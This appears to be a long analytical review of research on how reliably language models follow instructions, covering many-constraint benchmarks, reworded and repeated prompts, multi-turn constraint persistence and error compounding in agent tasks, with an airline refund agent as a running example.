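Some of the failures have little to do with constraints. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), including any reasoning before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth under that limit and second when Vasileva raised it to 16,384, which is the setting in the table. A higher limit also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five. The checking programs also made mistakes. In a sample of failures on one ordering puzzle, about 27% of the answers were right, but the program could not read their format.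 The programs also wrongly passed some responses, and 82% of those that passed the constraint on code blocks contained empty code blocks.

### Which constraints fail first

Each added constraint lowers the pass rate for constraints on a text's structure, such as the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, by about 7.3% of the rate they had alone. For constraints on particular words or letters, the drop is about 3.6%. Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time across constraint lists of all lengths. They avoided a given word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across all lengths.

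A likely reason is that meeting a count depends on the whole response, while avoiding a forbidden word only requires never choosing it. Vasileva supports this by comparing the pass rate with a score that gives credit for near misses. When a prompt required every word to be different, responses scored 79% on average but passed only 28% of the time. The models evidently understood the requirement and followed it for most of the text. Pass rates also tended to fall fastest, as the list of constraints grew, for constraints with a large gap between the two measures.

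Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no response could satisfy, to see which constraint a model would give up. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, such as banning "e" and requiring "telephone", models used the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. When one constraint banned digits and another required numbers in digits, models obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and almost never met the requirement. When given longer lists of constraints that couldn't all be met, models mostly followed the simple ones, such as avoiding a forbidden word, and missed exact counts.

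These preferences are fairly consistent, but they reflect the type of constraint rather than its importance. None of the prompts tells the model which constraint matters more, so the experiment can't show whether models would respect such a ranking. The scoring also gives no credit for pointing out the contradiction, which users would often want. When the refund agent's 80-word limit conflicts with the requirement to list the details, the airline would presumably prefer a longer message, and saying so in the policy would be safer than relying on the model's preferences.

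### Are the failures independent?

Harada and colleagues tested the product rule with ManyIFEval, which adds one to ten compatible constraints to each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval. For six models, they multiplied the pass rates of the constraints in each prompt and compared the result with the observed rate of satisfying all of them. For prompts with ten constraints, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they measured each constraint's pass rate alone, but by only two when they measured it alongside nine other constraints.

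The test is less demanding than it looks for the three smallest models, because they satisfied all ten constraints at most 4% of the time and any prediction near zero would have done well. The larger models provide better evidence:

| Model | Per-constraint rate at ten | Product rule's prediction | Observed all-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
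| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 43% | 39% |

The product rule therefore works well for these models, provided that the pass rates come from prompts with the same number of constraints. GPT-4o kept 94% of constraints when it had only one, which would predict that it keeps all ten in a ten-constraint prompt 54% of the time. The actual rate was less than half of that, because each constraint is harder to keep when there are others.

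Vasileva also concludes that failures are nearly independent, based on the correlation between failures for pairs of constraints. The correlation is 0 if failing one constraint doesn't change the likelihood of failing the other, and 1 if they always fail together. She calculated it for 601 pairs in each model, then took each pair's median across models. The mean over pairs was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same part of the output. For example, a model that writes one sentence too many breaks both the sentence count and an acrostic that needs exactly five sentences.

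Yet the product rule seems to fail badly on her main result. If models follow 40.7% of constraints when given eight, and the constraints are independent, they should follow all eight in $0.407^8$, or 0.08%, of responses. The observed rate is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Jensen's inequality is part of the explanation, because the 40.7% is an average over very different models. When given eight constraints, GPT-5.5 kept 80.2% of them, which predicts that it would keep all eight 17.1% of the time. The same calculation gives less than 1% for most of the other models. Averaging the models' individual predictions gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that.

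A small correlation between pairs also adds up, since eight constraints form 28 pairs. One way to estimate the effect is to let the pass rate vary from response to response, because some prompts are harder than others and some answers go wrong early. If the rate follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean $p$, and every pair of constraints has correlation $\rho$, then

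$$P(\text{all } n \text{ kept}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{p + i\theta}{1 + i\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0$ the formula reduces to $p^n$. With $\rho = 0.067$ and each model's own rate at eight constraints, the average predicted chance of following all eight rises from 1.5% to about 2.7%, so a correlation that seems negligible for one pair of constraints nearly doubles it.

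The remaining gap probably comes from responses that fail as a whole, which a median across models can hide. Vasileva asked models to put their final text between answer tags so that the checking programs would ignore any notes around it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses. In the rest, the programs also checked its reasoning, which broke many constraints at once, while its tagged answers tended to satisfy every constraint. On prompts with eight constraints, Gemini satisfied 30.2% of them. If all of those were in perfect responses, Gemini alone would add two percentage points to the 15-model average rate of perfect responses, compared with almost nothing if constraints failed independently. Refusals have a similar effect, and they made up about half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on prompts that were possible to satisfy.

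Claude Opus 4.7 shows the same clustering within one leading model. When given five constraints, it satisfied 80.2% of them on average. The product rule predicts that 33% of its responses would satisfy all five, but at least 50% did, since the share of perfect responses did not fall below 50% until there were six constraints.

Vasileva compares her results with an independence baseline, but the comparison can't show whether constraints affect one another. Models score 26 points above the baseline even on prompts with a single constraint, where there is no other constraint to affect the result. The baseline probably uses pass rates averaged over constraint lists of all lengths, which are too low for short lists.

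Her evidence supports the narrower claim that most pairs of compatible constraints don't interfere with each other much, but that doesn't mean the constraints in a whole response fail independently. The product rule is a reasonable first estimate if the tester measures each pass rate with all the constraints present, though it will be too pessimistic for a model that often fails all of them at once.

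### Eighty rules or 5,000 keywords

Vasileva concludes that instruction following becomes unreliable beyond five or six constraints, but that number depends heavily on her choice of constraints. On ManyIFEval, whose constraints are easier, o3-mini satisfied all ten constraints in 78% of responses at its highest effort setting, even though it is a small reasoning model more than a year older than GPT-5.5.

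Lists in other experiments are far longer. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. The table gives the share of responses that followed every rule:

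| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 80 rules, only four of 800 responses were perfect, and at 120 and 160 none were.

The decline is steeper than a fixed error rate would produce. If each rule is broken independently, Claude Sonnet 5's result at ten rules implies an error rate of about 0.6% per rule. At that rate, 77% of its responses to 40 rules would have been perfect. Only 23.8% were, which implies an error rate of about 3.5% per rule, more than five times as high. The rate rose even though the five structural rules, which Eliav considers the harder kind, fell from half of the list at ten rules to an eighth at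 40.

IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), reaches 500 constraints by using only one type. Each constraint requires the model to include a given word in a business report. According to Kutomanov's summary, even the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given 500, and most errors were omissions. As the number of words grew, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost perfect up to a point and then deteriorated quickly, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

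Newer models do far better on this test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun, apparently from May 2026, with lists drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5. But it repeated the original test on three older models and came within about ten points of the published results at 500 words, and within three points on short lists. A large improvement since 2025 therefore seems real, though the exact figure for GPT-5.5 is less certain.

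GPT-5.5's result with 5,000 keywords uses a different measure from its result on Vasileva's constraints, where it satisfies seven less than half the time. The 99% for keywords is a per-constraint pass rate. It still leaves about 50 of the 5,000 words missing, so a report with that score would fail an all-or-nothing check. To have an even chance of including every word, the model could miss only about one word in 7,200.

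The experiments also use very different constraints. Including a given word is among the easiest for a model to follow, and in Vasileva's experiment compliance with it was among the slowest to decline. A business report can get longer to fit more required words, and adding a forgotten word rarely affects the others. But adding one word can break a constraint the model had already satisfied when the text must have an exact word count, a fixed number of sentences and an alphabetical order. Eliav's essays fall in between, since most of their rules concern single words but the text has to stay short.

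Arize concludes that developers can now put thousands of detailed instructions in one prompt, but notes that the test measures only whether the response includes named items. This limitation weakens the conclusion, because a refund policy with 2,000 conditions would require the model to work out which ones apply, and a list of keywords does not test that.

### A standard unit of load

If seven constraints can be harder to follow than 500, the number of constraints means little without a common unit. Kutomanov proposed one in October 2026, using a test in which each rule is an instruction to replace one word with another in meaningless text. A program can determine the correct output at every position. The rules are equally simple and don't affect one another, so a list of 40 should be twice the load of a list of 20. A model's instruction capacity is the number of rules at which it still makes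 a chosen share of the replacements correctly.

GPT-4o mini could follow 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy, measured over 2,958 requests with 642,430 replacements. This capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules at the highest density of words to replace. Accuracy also depended on the length of the text and on how far into it a word appeared, so describing a model's performance takes several numbers even on this simple test.

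Kutomanov measured only GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so the contribution is the method rather than the figure. The 95% level is also lenient, because if each of 38 rules applied once and failures were independent, only 14% of the outputs would be entirely correct. The larger uncertainty is whether the unit applies to ordinary prompts. Kutomanov hopes to use it to express the load of any prompt. That would require showing, for instance, that a rule about partly flown trips adds as much load as some fixed number of word replacements.

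### The order and layout of a list

Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and its pass rate. The average correlation had a magnitude of 0.029, and its direction changed with the length of the list. This suggests that developers who cannot shorten a list would gain little compliance by reordering it.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, found that a constraint's position in the list had a clearer effect, but its direction differed between models. They gave seven models up to 20 constraints of the kind a company might use, such as writing in a given tone or avoiding unsupported superlatives. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were more likely to follow constraints near the start of the list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. Vasileva reports the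 effect by list length rather than by model, so opposite tendencies may have cancelled out in her data.

The effect of position may also depend on the length of the list. On IFScale, according to Kutomanov's review, position made little difference in short lists. In lists of 150 to 200 words, models missed words near the end noticeably more often than words near the start, and in the longest lists the errors were spread evenly again. The review also covers an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which several models did best when the hardest constraints came first.

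Layout has similarly inconsistent effects. Eliav wrote the same rules as a formatted list, plain lines, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's per-constraint rate by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. At 40 rules, Gemini scored 18 points lower with prose than with plain lines, often because it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. A developer can test a few arrangements on the model they use, but should probably test them again after switching models. No arrangement Eliav tested prevented the collapse at 80 rules.

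### What artificial constraints can show

Constraints with no practical purpose, such as requiring an essay's sentence lengths to form a palindrome, are useful in experiments because a program can check them exactly and researchers can combine them at will. This lets researchers separate the effect of a longer list from that of a harder task. Experiments with these constraints give good evidence that following one constraint becomes harder when a model must also follow others.

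Experiments that add constraints to a single response are a poor guide to how many rules a particular product can support. Vasileva excluded requirements such as a formal tone or factual accuracy because no program can check them reliably. She estimates that real systems usually combine two to six broad constraints and describes her twelve-constraint prompts as a stress test. A model may also follow familiar requirements more easily than odd ones, since its training data probably contains many more examples of the familiar ones.

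Harada and colleagues' second benchmark, StyleMBPP, is closer to ordinary work. It adds up to six style rules to short programming tasks. The share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as rules were added, but the share that also followed every rule fell sharply for most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. GPT-4o, by contrast, followed all six rules in 68% of programs. Claude's drop looks more like a clash between specific rules than a general overload. The cause may be a rule that asked for the text of a software licence, whose lines are long unless the model breaks them up.

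Vasileva's software removed impossible combinations of constraints, but a company's prompt often grows one rule at a time without anyone checking for conflicts. Realistic constraints may therefore interfere with each other more than hers do. Purpura and colleagues found that requiring particular keywords made several models less likely to meet a readability target, because the keywords were often long or technical. One weakness of their study is that a judge model scored the less mechanical constraints, and such judges can be lenient.

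Most of the refund agent's rules also differ from all of these constraints because they govern actions, such as checking who the customer is before opening a booking. Only the valid JSON, the 80-word limit and the list of details describe the text of a response. Many of the action rules depend on facts that the agent discovers as it works. An action rule may be easier to follow than an exact word count, because it requires one decision rather than constant tracking. But the agent has to recognise when the rule applies, perhaps many steps after reading it, and a single response to a complete list of constraints cannot test that.

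## Tests that repeat, reword or prolong the same request

A test that gives a model each prompt once cannot show whether the model would follow the instruction again. An airline needs to know this because thousands of customers will make much the same refund request in different words, some of them late in a long conversation. Researchers have studied these situations by running one task several times, changing a request slightly, and keeping an instruction in force over many turns.

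### Running the same task again

In 2024, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o, then among the best models, repeatedly attempt the tasks in τ-bench's simulated shop. It completed 61% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on every one of eight attempts.

If every attempt at every task independently had a 61% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row on $0.61^8$, or 1.9%, of the tasks. The observed figure is 13 times as high because failures cluster on particular tasks. For example, an agent that always completes a quarter of the tasks, and completes the others 48% of the time, would produce both of GPT-4o's results. Under the beta formula from the previous section, those results imply a correlation of about 0.42 between two attempts at the same task, compared with Vasileva's average of 0.067 for two constraints in the same response.

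Clustering makes failures easier to find. A task that fails half the time will almost certainly fail at least once in eight runs, so the airline can identify it and send such cases to a human. But if the agent breaks a rule in one run out of a hundred, there is only an 8% chance that eight runs will reveal it.

The simulated customer in τ-bench can phrase its messages differently in each run, so the input isn't strictly the same, and pass^8 reflects randomness in both the agent and the customer.

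Dong and colleagues removed the second source of variation by sending four models each IFEval prompt ten times, word for word, with random sampling switched on. Llama-3.3-70B followed 498 prompts (92.1%) in an ordinary single-attempt test and 463 (85.6%) in all ten repeats. If every attempt had an independent 92.1% chance of success, it would have followed only 44% in all ten. The counts mean that, of the prompts the model followed in the single test, it followed at most 93% in every repeat. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, that maximum is 73%. The comparison is slightly uneven because in the single test the models always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling.

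A reasonably strong model that has followed a request once will usually follow the identical request again. But exact repetition is rare in customer service, and a model can answer one wording correctly every time while always failing on another.

### Ten versions of each request

To test small changes, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, which adds nine versions to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. One original asks for a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words. The new versions are of three types:

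- Rephrasings keep the requirement and change the wording, for example to "a blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long".
- Distractors add a compatible requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The verifier ignores the addition and checks only the original constraint.
- Reconfigurations change the requirement itself, for example to "around 450 words". Where a constraint has nothing to adjust, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

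A language model wrote three versions of each type, and another checked that each version was possible to satisfy and matched the program that would score it. The checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. It also found errors in IFEval, which Dong and colleagues corrected. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but its verifier required fewer than six. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas.

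The measure, reliable@k, is the share of cases in which a model passes all $k$ versions. It is calculated like the all-constraints pass rate, with versions in place of constraints, and at $k = 1$ it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. The models mostly responded without random sampling, so the score reflects changes in the request rather than luck.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The table shows the best model in each group and the two models with the largest relative drops. Each of the three middle columns covers the original prompt and three versions of it, all of the same type.

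| Model | Original | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten versions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

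Because the original is one of the ten versions, the last column shows the share of prompts that a model followed in their original form but failed in at least one variation. For GPT-5, that share was 18.3%.

Failures cluster here too. If failures were independent, GPT-5, with an accuracy of 95.9%, would pass all ten versions in $0.959^{10}$, or about 66%, of cases, but it passed all ten in 78.4%. This gap probably understates the clustering, because the new versions seem to be somewhat harder than the originals, and a lower average pass rate would reduce the 66% figure.

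The headline figure overstates the effect of rewording alone. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, only 5.5 points below its accuracy on the original. The distractors and reconfigurations did more harm, but they also change the task. A distractor adds a constraint, so some of its effect is presumably the extra load that Harada and colleagues measured. A new word limit can also be harder to meet than the old one. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of Qwen3-8B's responses fail.

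The type of constraint also matters. Averaged over six strong models, the drop from ordinary accuracy to reliable@10 was only 3.1 points for giving a response a title, but 41.0 points for writing entirely in capital letters. For JSON output, which the refund agent's payment program depends on, the average fell from 92.5% to 56.8%. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 52.9%. These drops are worrying because developers use JSON constantly, though GPT-5's 52.9% is nine cases out of 17, a small sample.

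### Does reliability reorder the models?

Dong and colleagues call this kind of reliability a second-order property, meaning that accuracy doesn't measure it. Their main example is Gemma-3-27B, which ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

The jump is less impressive than it sounds because the open models in second to eighth place on reliable@10 all scored between 61.2% and 63.4%. With 541 cases, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so another set of prompts could easily put them in a different order. On both accuracy and reliable@10, GPT-5 leads the proprietary models, Llama-3.3-70B leads the open ones, and Qwen3-0.6B comes last. A model's accuracy is a fairly good guide to its reliable@10, but the measures are not interchangeable, since Gemma's score fell less than those of several models with higher accuracy.

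A score of 78.4% means that GPT-5 failed at least one of the ten versions in about a fifth of the cases. A single customer would see failures less often, because each customer sends only one version of a request. If GPT-5 failed only one version in each of these cases, a customer with a randomly chosen version would meet a failure about 2% of the time. The real rate is likely to be higher, because some cases fail on several versions. The airline's customers will between them send all ten versions, so the airline will eventually see a failure in all of these cases.

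The ten versions are also only a sample of what customers might write. When Dong and colleagues added more rephrasings, scores kept falling until there were about 16. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored similarly with few versions, but GPT-4.1 mini did better than Qwen3-8B with more. All the prompts are in English, and a model wrote the variations, so they may be tidier than messages from real customers. Some system prompts that gave the model a persona also reduced reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, so a company that gives its agent a name and a personality would benefit from testing with them in place.

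### Repetition and variation together

IFEval++ varies the request but holds the model's randomness fixed, whereas in deployment both vary at once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) aimed to measure both together, on questions that most people find easy. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

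The results are much more recent than those for IFEval++. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, so it could not dependably answer about ten of the 136 families. The weakest of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed only 18.6% of the families.

When one success in four attempts is enough, the five best models score 100%. They can answer every family, so their failures come from inconsistency rather than inability. The inconsistency is still concentrated. If family pass^4 requires success on all four attempts at each of four questions, as its name suggests, a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would pass only 61% of the families.

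Most of the exam tests something other than instruction following. Only 13 of the 136 families belong to the category for following formatting instructions and prohibitions. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, and mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture, account for 73% of the wrong answers. The overall score therefore shows that current leading models can be inconsistent on easy tasks, but it doesn't measure how often they would break a rule such as a refund policy.

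Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter makes the exam better at telling strong models apart, but the scores probably overstate how often the models fail on simple questions in general.

### Keeping an instruction in force

Some tests measure whether a model keeps following an instruction after the conversation moves on to other questions. For example, a customer who writes "please answer in Spanish" at the start expects later answers to be in Spanish too.

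In two 2024 benchmarks, both summarised by Kutomanov, models complied less as conversations went on. Multi-IF extends IFEval to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, adding one constraint at the second turn and another at the third. All 14 models got worse with every turn. The score of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from 87.7% to 70.7%, and models increasingly broke constraints they had followed earlier in the conversation. MMMT-IF consists of questions about images over up to 20 turns, with as many as six constraints in force. Averaged over three models, the per-constraint pass rate fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth.

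In both benchmarks the list of constraints grows with the conversation, so later turns are harder because the conversation is longer and because there are more constraints to follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's per-constraint rate on MMMT-IF dropped from 100% with one constraint in force to 74% with six. Some of the decline over turns therefore comes from the longer list, which also lowers compliance in single responses.

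To separate the two effects, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They took constraints from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and discarded those that models satisfy without being asked or that judge models disagree about. In each conversation, a simulated user with a particular job and interests asks 50 everyday questions. Some conversations have the same one or three constraints from the first turn to the last. In others, the user adds constraints one by one or replaces earlier ones. A response passes only if it meets every constraint in force at that turn.

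With one constraint throughout, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Because the number of constraints didn't change, this is better evidence than Multi-IF's results that compliance declines with the length of the conversation itself. With three constraints from the start, accuracy fell by 38%.

When the three constraints arrived one by one, accuracy fell 63%, but the first turn had only one constraint and the last had three. It is fairer to compare turns with the same number of constraints. In conversations where a new constraint arrived every five turns, the third arrived at turn 11, and accuracy then dropped below that of conversations with all three from the start. When a new constraint arrived every ten turns, the same thing happened at turn 21. So constraints seem harder to keep when they accumulate than when a user states them together,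 though by less than the difference between 63% and 38% suggests.

The conversations in which a new constraint replaced an old one help to explain the decline. After each replacement, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation. The models could evidently still follow a new instruction that late, but they struggled with instructions that were several turns old. Accuracy fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, so the length of the conversation or the presence of a cancelled instruction may also have some effect.

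Part of the decline may be due to lost text. When a conversation became too long for a model's context, the test dropped the oldest turns, which may have included the constraint. Canaverde and colleagues address this with a fifth set of conversations, which mixes additions and replacements so that every constraint in force appeared within the previous 15 turns. Average accuracy there still fell by 27%, which suggests that lost text isn't the whole cause, although these conversations may also have carried more constraints towards the end than at the beginning.

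### How far to trust the fifty-turn results

GPT-oss-120B judged every response in SEQUOR. Canaverde and colleagues tested this judge on answers that other models had written either to satisfy a constraint or to break it. It identified 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the compliant answers, so it errs towards strictness, unlike the lenient judge in Harada and colleagues' comparison. The reference answers may contain a few mistakes, since people inspected only some of them. If the judge's errors are independent, a model that always kept three constraints would score only about 69%, so some of the gap between one constraint and three comes from the judge. The decline over turns is less likely to come from the judge, which assessed each turn separately and so should not have become stricter later on.

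The choice of models is a larger limitation. Ten of the 11 were open models, several of them small, and the eleventh was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. Gemini did best and declined much less than the average. Its decline was at most 12% with a single constraint, 25% with three from the start and 40% when constraints accumulated. In the last two settings it still finished below 60%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably decline less, but SEQUOR doesn't show by how much.

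Per-turn accuracy also doesn't show how many conversations are free of breaches. If a model keeps a constraint on 90% of turns, the share of conversations without a breach could be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on how the failures cluster. Canaverde and colleagues report only the averages for each turn.

The simulated user in SEQUOR also never reacts to a broken constraint. A real customer who suddenly got an answer in English would probably complain, and the complaint would work as a reminder. The simulated user's next question doesn't depend on the last answer either, so a mistake at turn 10 doesn't make turn 11 harder. An agent that uses tools is more exposed to its earlier errors, because the result of one step becomes the input to the next.

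## Experiments that lengthen the agent's task

Using one pass rate for every step in the product rule assumes that earlier mistakes don't affect later ones. Testing that assumption requires making a task longer while keeping each step equally hard, and recording where errors occur.

### A running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that tests only execution, meaning whether a model can carry out steps that someone else has chosen. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57. The model needs no planning or outside knowledge, because the words it receives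 determine each step and the dictionary contains their values. The task is also a simple test of a standing instruction, because the model must apply the same rule at every turn.

A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount. A model that reports 60 instead of 57 has made an error, but if the next word is worth 10 and it reports 70, the second turn is correct. Turn accuracy therefore doesn't count errors carried over from earlier turns.

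All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy also fell as the run went on. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping a running total.

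The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

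Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, this experiment shows that earlier errors cause later ones, at least in models that answer without reasoning first.

### Models that reason before they answer

The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers were right or all wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers rather than plausible continuations. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning doesn't refer back to earlier answers. A wrong answer doesn't affect the next one if the model works out the total again from the list of words, but starting again is harder for a refund agent that has cancelled the wrong flight.

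Merely prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one response. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 9,750 steps. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models can probably handle longer lists.

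Other evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't always prevent the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that reasoning models are much more accurate than ordinary ones, but both are less likely to get an item right after getting more of the earlier items wrong. These errors were the models' own, and harder questions may produce more of them both early and late, so the pattern doesn't show that early errors caused later ones. The experiment with artificial histories avoids this problem, but it tested only one family of reasoning models on one task.

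Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task is correct.

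### How often one error follows another

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how errors cluster in real agent runs, using labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect if the decision was wrong given what the agent knew and led away from any solution.

| Type of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
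|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use through a terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These rates pool many runs, so they don't show how much of the effect is causal. An agent makes more errors throughout a hard task, which puts wrong steps next to each other even if none causes the next. But differences between runs could explain the whole 40.4% only if the average wrong step came from a run in which about 40% of the steps were wrong.

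As with constraints in a single response, clustering of errors raises the chance of a result with no errors. If the software engineering rates applied at every step, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. For a run of 28 steps, the average length in this domain, the product rule would predict a 25% chance of no errors, but with clustering the chance would be about 42%.

Self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of a flawless run either, because such a run contains no earlier errors for the model to copy. Instead, it turns one error into several and makes recovery harder. Only the 3.0% rate matters for a rule that the agent must never break, but the 40.4% also matters for a task that the agent can still complete after an error.

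Agents fix many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and the agents fixed 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Three models fixed between 46% and 66% of their errors on the OSWorld benchmark, while GPT-5 fixed 33% on a separate set of web tasks. Small models can do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong steps on tasks that require several rounds of tool use.

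Feedback from the environment seems to matter a great deal for recovering from mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software engineering agents still solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, while terminal agents solved 19%. The software agents usually overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning, but a failing test exposed it. The terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. The refund agent is in a worse position than either if the payment program accepts a wrong amount without returning an error.

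### Does success fall faster than geometrically?

If the error rate is constant, the product rule predicts that success falls geometrically, so doubling the number of steps squares the chance of completing the task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than this. They gave ten open models 396 tasks, with three attempts at each task in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. The tasks fall into four groups by how long a human would need. The table gives results for the simpler harness. The first row shows the average share of tasks completed, and the other rows show partial-credit scores, which reward finishing some of a task's parts.

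| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit: software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit: web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit: documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

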